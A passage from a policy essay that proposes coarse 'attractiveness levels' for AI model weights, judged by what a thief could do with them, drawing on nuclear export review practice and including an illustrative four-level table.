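If S could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 2, quoting it to one decimal place is pointless. Officials may not want a number anyway. The National Research Council found that policy makers rarely used the nuclear scoring methods. Some distrusted a single value for a complex problem and worried about being bound by it. They did use short lists of questions. Every American nuclear cooperation agreement comes with an assessment that must address nine requirements, and the office that reviews nuclear exports answers the same seven questions each time.

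A scheme for weights could do the same thing with four levels. These are also invented for illustration:

| Level | Test | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| High | A plausible thief could use the weights to do something important that it could not do any other way within a year | An unreleased model far ahead of public ones |
| Medium | Other routes exist, but they are much slower, more expensive or easier to block | A current leading model |
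| Low | Free models match it on most tasks on an agreed list | A closed model from last year |
| Minimal | A free model is at least as good at every task on the list | A closed model that an open one has overtaken |

An assessor would answer the questions for each kind of thief and use the highest level. A model would be rated High because of the group with no other route to a biological attack, and nobody would have to put a price on the attack. A current model would also stay at Medium whether or not distillation was working that month, although its numerical score would swing between 0.3 and 1.

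Developers already make judgements like these informally. One developer's framework calls for no more than security level 3 for models that speed up AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its reason, which is that the "overall reduced impact of model weights" counts against security measures that would slow innovation. That is a claim about how much the weights alone are worth to a thief. If the company used attractiveness levels, it would have to say which thief it had in mind and what the alternatives were.

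Sorting models into levels brings back the sudden jumps of the nuclear tables. If a Minimal model needed no security at all, developers would be most tempted to exploit the line between Low and Minimal. A developer that chose its own list of tasks could leave out the task its model still did best. Someone else should therefore write the list, and doubtful cases should get the higher level. RAND's suggestion to keep a model under strict security until someone has assessed it would fit here too, with every new frontier model starting at High.

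Coarse levels are least helpful to a company that can isolate only one or two models but has five rated Medium. It would have to compare those five directly, considering one thief at a time. Rough estimates of V, F and R might still help, as long as nobody treated the result as a measurement.
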